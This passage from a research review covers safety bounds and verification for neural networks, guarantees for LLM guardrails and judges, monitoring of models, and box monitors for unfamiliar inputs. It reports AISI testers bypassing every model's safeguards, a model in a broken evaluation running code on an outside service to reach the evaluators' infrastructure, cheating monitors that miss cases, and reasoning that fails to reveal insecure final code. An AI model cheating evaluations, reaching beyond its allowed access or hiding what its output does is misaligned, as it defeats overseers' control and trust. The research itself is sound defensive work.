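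These bounds are proofs about very large networks, which Bensalem and his coauthors had not seen in 2023. But the replies were at most 32 tokens long, and longer replies take more computation. The method also requires the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. A "safe" verdict is only as reliable as the oracle, which in the toxicity test was itself a neural network. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute only a lower bound on the probability of harm, which can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

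Proofs that cover a whole range of inputs, such as those from interval methods, are still limited to much smaller networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the problems set in an annual contest for verifiers. One uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Another uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, with only two or three layers. In the text problem, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the classifier that reads the list, which has 128 hidden neurons, not the language model. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs from the tools, which would make such errors easier to catch.

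Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, state that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", and analysed GPT-2, a language model from 2019, one layer at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also gives bounds for individual attention layers of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Ladner and Althoff also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. The model is not robust in those cases, so no verifier, however fast, could prove that it is.

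### Guarantees for guardrails, and what monitors miss

A guardrail blocks or replaces unsafe requests and replies. In 2023, Huang and colleagues described it as "a very thin layer of protection" and asked whether guardrails should themselves be verified. Bensalem and Wu also co-wrote *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up review of guardrails.

Researchers have since begun to attach statistical guarantees to guardrails. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives an upper limit on the risk of unsafe output that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, the same form of guarantee that Bensalem and colleagues proposed for cars. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) provides error bounds for language models that judge whether another model's replies are safe. These bounds hold only while the other model's weights, settings and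 standing instructions and the distribution of prompts stay the same. Developers update their models often, and the 2023 survey cited evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed significantly between March and June of that year. An attacker who invents a new kind of prompt also changes the distribution, so the bounds can stop holding without anyone knowing.

Most defences, including training on human feedback, have no such guarantee, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). Knowledge about them comes largely from attempts to break them. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) summarises tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its testers bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose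 from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

Monitors that look for misbehaviour by the model itself also miss cases. AISI built one to detect cheating during its own evaluations, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and used hand-identified examples of cheating to estimate how often it misses a case. The institute treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. In one evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert in AISI's systems. This supports the survey's advice to combine new monitors with conventional ones, since a security alert does not depend on interpreting what the model writes.

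Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a monitor more to read. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether the answers follow from that reasoning. They looked at cases where code drafted in the reasoning of two such models passed a security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases. On the toxicity task, the corresponding figures were only 5.8% and 3.0%, so how far a monitor can rely on written reasoning depends on the task.

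Demand for monitoring has still grown. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), which draws on 25 expert interviews, argues that safety increasingly depends on auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Huang and colleagues had asked researchers to agree on what "out-of-distribution" means for a model that generates text, because existing work on monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs dealt with classifiers. Closed training data makes this harder, because outsiders cannot tell whether a test input is new to the model.

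## Detecting unfamiliar inputs at run time, 2021–2026

Since 2021 Bensalem has worked with Changshun Wu and others on monitors that detect out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs, meaning inputs of a kind absent from a network's training data. For an object detector trained only on cars, cyclists and pedestrians, those classes are in-distribution (ID) and a camel is OoD. Most of this work concerns object detectors, but in 2025 the group extended it to language models.

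### Why a network can be confident about something new

A classifier must assign every input to one of the classes it learned. Its last layer gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the detector above gives a camel the scores 1 for car, 2 for cyclist and 8 for pedestrian. Softmax then gives "pedestrian" a probability of 99.7%. With no class for "something else", this number means only that the camel scored much higher as a pedestrian than as a car or a cyclist. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) point out in *Outside the Box* that training does not correct this, because it does not teach networks to lower their confidence on novel inputs.

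In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to classify handwritten digits and then tested it on 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned a single digit a probability of at least 95%.

An object detector can also report an object that isn't there because the surroundings mislead it. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied these errors, which they call hallucinations, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*. Many false reports of birds came from pictures full of trees, where the detector was responding to the vegetation. In a car, a falsely detected pedestrian could trigger emergency braking.

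### How a box monitor works

A box monitor ignores the output probabilities and examines the values inside the network. Engineers build one in three steps:

1. They run the network on known data and record the values of the neurons in a chosen layer. Each input becomes a point with one coordinate per neuron.
2. They group nearby points into clusters.
3. For each cluster, they store the minimum and maximum in every dimension, which define a box.

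During operation, the monitor flags any input whose point lies outside every box.

Suppose the layer has two neurons, and the known data form two clusters that fill the boxes [1,2]×[2,3] and [6,7]×[7,8]. A new input produces the point (4,5), which lies in neither box, so the monitor flags it. A single box around all the data, [1,7]×[2,8], would accept the point even though no known input produced values near it.

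Even a small box can contain empty space. If the points of the first cluster lie along the diagonal from (1,2) to (2,3), its box still accepts the empty corner (1,3).

Henzinger and colleagues also tested other shapes, including "octagons", whose extra diagonal limits can cut off such corners. On handwritten digits, boxes on four layers caught more novel inputs and raised fewer false alarms than octagons on one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. Their monitor keeps separate boxes for each class and accepts an answer only if the point falls in a box for the class that the network predicted.

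Cheng and colleagues recount that other researchers independently reached the same idea through formal verification. A verifier cannot describe every image a camera might produce, but it can try to prove that the network's later layers give safe outputs for every point in a box. During operation, the monitor checks that each point stays inside the box, and the proof applies only while the monitor raises no alarm.

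### From single images to detected objects

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem worked on clustered boxes in 2021. Cheng and colleagues present clustering as their extension of the box monitor, although Henzinger and colleagues' algorithm already included it. In 2024 Bensalem's group introduced BAM (box abstraction monitors), which checks each detected object separately instead of the whole image. BAM runs after the detector and changes an object's label to "OoD" if the detector's internal values for that object look unfamiliar.

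Researchers often compare monitors by a measure called FPR95. They set the monitor's threshold so that it accepts 95% of ID objects, then measure the share of OoD objects that it wrongly accepts. He and colleagues give these figures for YOLO, a family of fast object detectors, trained on pictures of everyday objects:

| Method | What it measures | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| BAM | Position relative to the boxes | 53% |
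| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the closest stored examples | 54% |
| Softmax | The network's own confidence | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average, adjusted for the data's spread | 85% |

BAM did best here, but it still let through more than half of the unfamiliar objects.

### Errors in the standard tests

Part of the problem lay in the test data. Researchers label whole images as out-of-distribution (OoD), assuming they contain no object from a trained class. Bensalem and colleagues checked 1,852 such images with a detector that recognises more than 500 categories. It found 220 objects from trained classes in 104 of the images. These objects made up about 13% of everything the tested detectors reported.

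Suppose a detector reports 100 objects in supposedly unfamiliar images, but 13 are cars, which are familiar. The monitor wrongly accepts 40 of the 87 unfamiliar objects, an error rate of 46%. It also correctly accepts 12 of the cars, but the test counts these as errors, giving an FPR95 of 52%. In the real data, counting familiar objects as unfamiliar raised FPR95 by 5.6 percentage points for a detector trained on BDD-100K, a set of driving images, and by 9.9 points for one trained on everyday objects.

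The opposite error affects the threshold. Suppose engineers set it using 1,000 detections, of which 40 are unlabelled out-of-distribution (OoD) objects, such as camels that the detector mistook for something else. To accept 95%, the monitor may reject only 50 detections. If it correctly rejects the 40 OoD objects, it can reject only 10 of the 960 known objects. The threshold is then looser than intended, so more unfamiliar objects get through in the test. Bensalem and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD-100K test images contain at least one OoD object.

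Unusual members of a known class also loosen the threshold. The monitor rated some oddly shaped or coloured birds as less familiar than most of the truly unfamiliar objects. When the team removed such cases, BAM's FPR95 fell from 53% to 45%. The lower figure is less relevant to practice, because a detector in use will encounter unusual birds.

### Training on look-alikes

A monitor can examine an object only after the detector has reported it, so He and colleagues also changed the detector. YOLO learns to ignore background, and they taught it to treat look-alikes, objects that resemble the trained classes without belonging to them, as background too. A language model suggested categories of look-alikes, which the team checked by hand. They collected about 2,000 images and trained the detector for 20 more passes over these and its original data, counting any object it reported in a look-alike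 image as an error.

They tested it on two new sets of about 1,000 images each. The "near" set shows objects similar to the trained classes, and the "far" set shows less similar objects or plain background. Neither set shares categories with the look-alikes used in training. The extended journal version, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), reports a 91% cut in false detections for YOLO on BDD-100K. It also covers tests on Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions before classifying them, and RT-DETR, which uses a transformer. The table gives the number of false detections for detectors trained on BDD-100K, with a KNN monitor as the filter.

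| Detector and test set | Original | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 | 89% |
| YOLO, far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 | 93% |
| Faster R-CNN, near | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 | 92% |
| Faster R-CNN, far | 1,634 | 813 | 242 | 167 | 90% |
| RT-DETR, near | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 | 83% |
| RT-DETR, far | 1,220 | 708 | 426 | 240 | 80% |

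The paper's abstract attributes the 91% reduction in false detections to fine-tuning, but that figure also includes the filter's effect. Over both YOLO test sets, fine-tuning alone removed 84% of the false detections and the filter alone removed 46%. The team chose KNN over its own box monitor because KNN did slightly better overall. The 91% figure also depends on a threshold that was chosen without the unusual examples of known classes. With those examples included, the published error rates imply that 150 false detections would remain instead of 127, which lowers the reduction to 89%.

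Fine-tuning lowered YOLO's mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure, by about one percentage point from about 26%. That loss does not include the effect of the filter, which by design rejects about one in twenty detections of known objects. If a rejected object is a pedestrian, the system needs a safe response to "unfamiliar object", such as slowing down. Fine-tuning with look-alikes closer to the trained classes removed more false detections but lowered accuracy slightly more.

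Engineers can also use the method to repair a specific fault. A detector trained on BDD-100K often mistook horses for pedestrians. Fine-tuning it on 200 pictures of horses cut its false detections on 1,500 other horse pictures by more than 80%.

This repair has a drawback on the road. A car will at least brake if its detector mistakes a horse for a pedestrian. After fine-tuning, the detector may report nothing although the horse is still in the way, so another component has to detect the obstacle, as the depth and motion check did in FOCETA's parking system.

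Some mistakes remained after both fine-tuning and filtering. The detector classified a white tiger cub as a cat, a monkey on grass as a bird, and a clothed sculpture of a bear as a person.

### Boxes on a language model

The 2023 survey had raised the issue of what "out-of-distribution" should mean for a model that generates text. In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose a practical definition for models that a developer has fine-tuned for one subject. They treat a question as unfamiliar if it does not resemble the fine-tuning questions. The developer has those questions, so the monitor does not need the model's original training data.

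Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of small matrices beside a layer. One matrix compresses the layer's input into a short list of numbers. The monitor LoRA-BAM clusters these lists and puts a box around each cluster. Tight boxes would reject many reworded questions, so LoRA-BAM moves each side outward by Δ times the cluster's standard deviation in that dimension. If a cluster runs from 1 to 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and Δ is 0.5, the box runs from 0.85 to 2.15. The team chose Δ so that the monitor accepts 95% of known questions.

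They also added a term to the training objective that penalises the distance between a question's internal values and those of a paraphrase. This draws the known questions together, so the boxes need less widening.

The team fine-tuned a model on medical exam questions and compared LoRA-BAM with Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity, which measures how close two lists of numbers are in direction. The table shows the share of questions each monitor rejected. A good monitor rejects few of the reworded medical questions and many of the others.

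| Questions | LoRA-BAM | Mahalanobis | Cosine | LoRA-BAM without the added term (Δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, reworded | 3% | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Anatomy | 55% | 25% | 17% | 22% |
| Biology | 58% | 49% | 41% | 34% |
| Nutrition | 91% | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| Law | 95% | 96% | 97% | 55% |
| Computer science | 84% | 77% | 81% | 54% |

LoRA-BAM's advantage is largest on subjects close to medicine, but it depends on the added training term. Without that term, Mahalanobis distance rejected more questions than LoRA-BAM in every unfamiliar subject except nutrition, and it rejected fewer reworded medical questions. Developers who have already fine-tuned a model would have to train it again to get the better results.

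The experiment was also small. It used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and few random seeds. Each subject had 100 questions, so the 55% for anatomy has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Chance could explain the gap in biology but is very unlikely to explain the nutrition result. The team plans tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

### Graded scores and hypothesis tests in 2026

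Henzinger and colleagues' monitor only accepts or rejects an input. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) builds on it by adding a graded score. One version counts the dimensions in which a point exceeds the limits of the nearest box, and another adds up the distances. In the two-neuron example, the point (4,5) exceeds both limits of the first box by 2, so its count is 2 and its distance is 4. The point (2.1, 2.5) is outside that box by only 0.1 in one dimension. Engineers can use the graded score to treat a narrow miss differently from a distant one. The method also monitors several layers at once.

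On ImageNet-1K, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a version of this score had an FPR95 of 22% for images far from the known classes, against 34% for KNN. For images close to the known classes, its FPR95 was 66%, and the best method in the comparison wrongly accepted 60%. The main comparison does not include BAM, so it does not show which box method is better.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) addresses a weakness of using one threshold for every object. Its "boxes" are the rectangles a detector draws in an image, not ranges of internal values. Small objects and objects cut off by the image's edge tend to look less familiar, even when they belong to a known class. With a threshold meant to reject 5% of known objects, the actual rate in the driving data ranged from zero to 36.6%, depending on size and position.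 A monitor with an acceptable average rejection rate could therefore reject many distant pedestrians.

Their method compares each object only with known objects of similar size and position. If k of the n reference objects look at least as unfamiliar as the new object, its rank is (k + 1)/(n + 1), and the test flags the object if its rank is below 5%. The chance of wrongly flagging a known object is at most 5% in each group, provided that new known objects are statistically interchangeable with the reference ones. In the driving data, the actual rates ranged from 2.6% to 5.8%. In one case the detector called a giraffe a horse with 96% confidence, but the giraffe's rank was 0.2%, so the test flagged it.

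This limit applies only to false alarms. On the driving benchmarks, the method accepted 24% of the unfamiliar objects in one test set and 14% in the other. Lee and colleagues cite the count by Bensalem's group of mislabelled objects in the standard benchmark, but they use that benchmark anyway, so the errors may affect their results too. They also found that, on one pairing of datasets, their score partly separated the two sets of images using patches that contained no object, so some of the apparent success in detecting unfamiliar objects there comes from differences between the photographs.

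### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A monitor on the road has no correct answer to compare with the network's output, so it uses unfamiliarity as indirect evidence of error. This evidence can mislead, because a network may classify an unfamiliar input correctly or a familiar one incorrectly. For example, it can misclassify a pedestrian in an ordinary street scene even when its internal values fall well inside a box. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside a box may not belong to the same class as the data that formed the box. Lee and colleagues' test accepted a zebra that the detector had labelled a horse.

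An unfamiliar input can also be harmless. The unusual birds were still birds, and a model fine-tuned on medical exams may answer an anatomy question correctly. The LoRA-BAM experiment counted the questions the monitor rejected, not the model's wrong answers, so it does not show how many mistakes the monitor would prevent.

FPR95 measures a detector's errors only on the unfamiliar objects that researchers chose for a test, and nobody knows in advance which ones a car will meet, so it cannot replace the bounds on a box's error rate from the 2023 work on provable guarantees. Cheng and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the field still lacked a rigorous approach to designing and validating OoD detectors, including principles for collecting the data. They cited their own demonstration as a counterexample, because it tested a digit-reading network with clothing as the only unfamiliar input.
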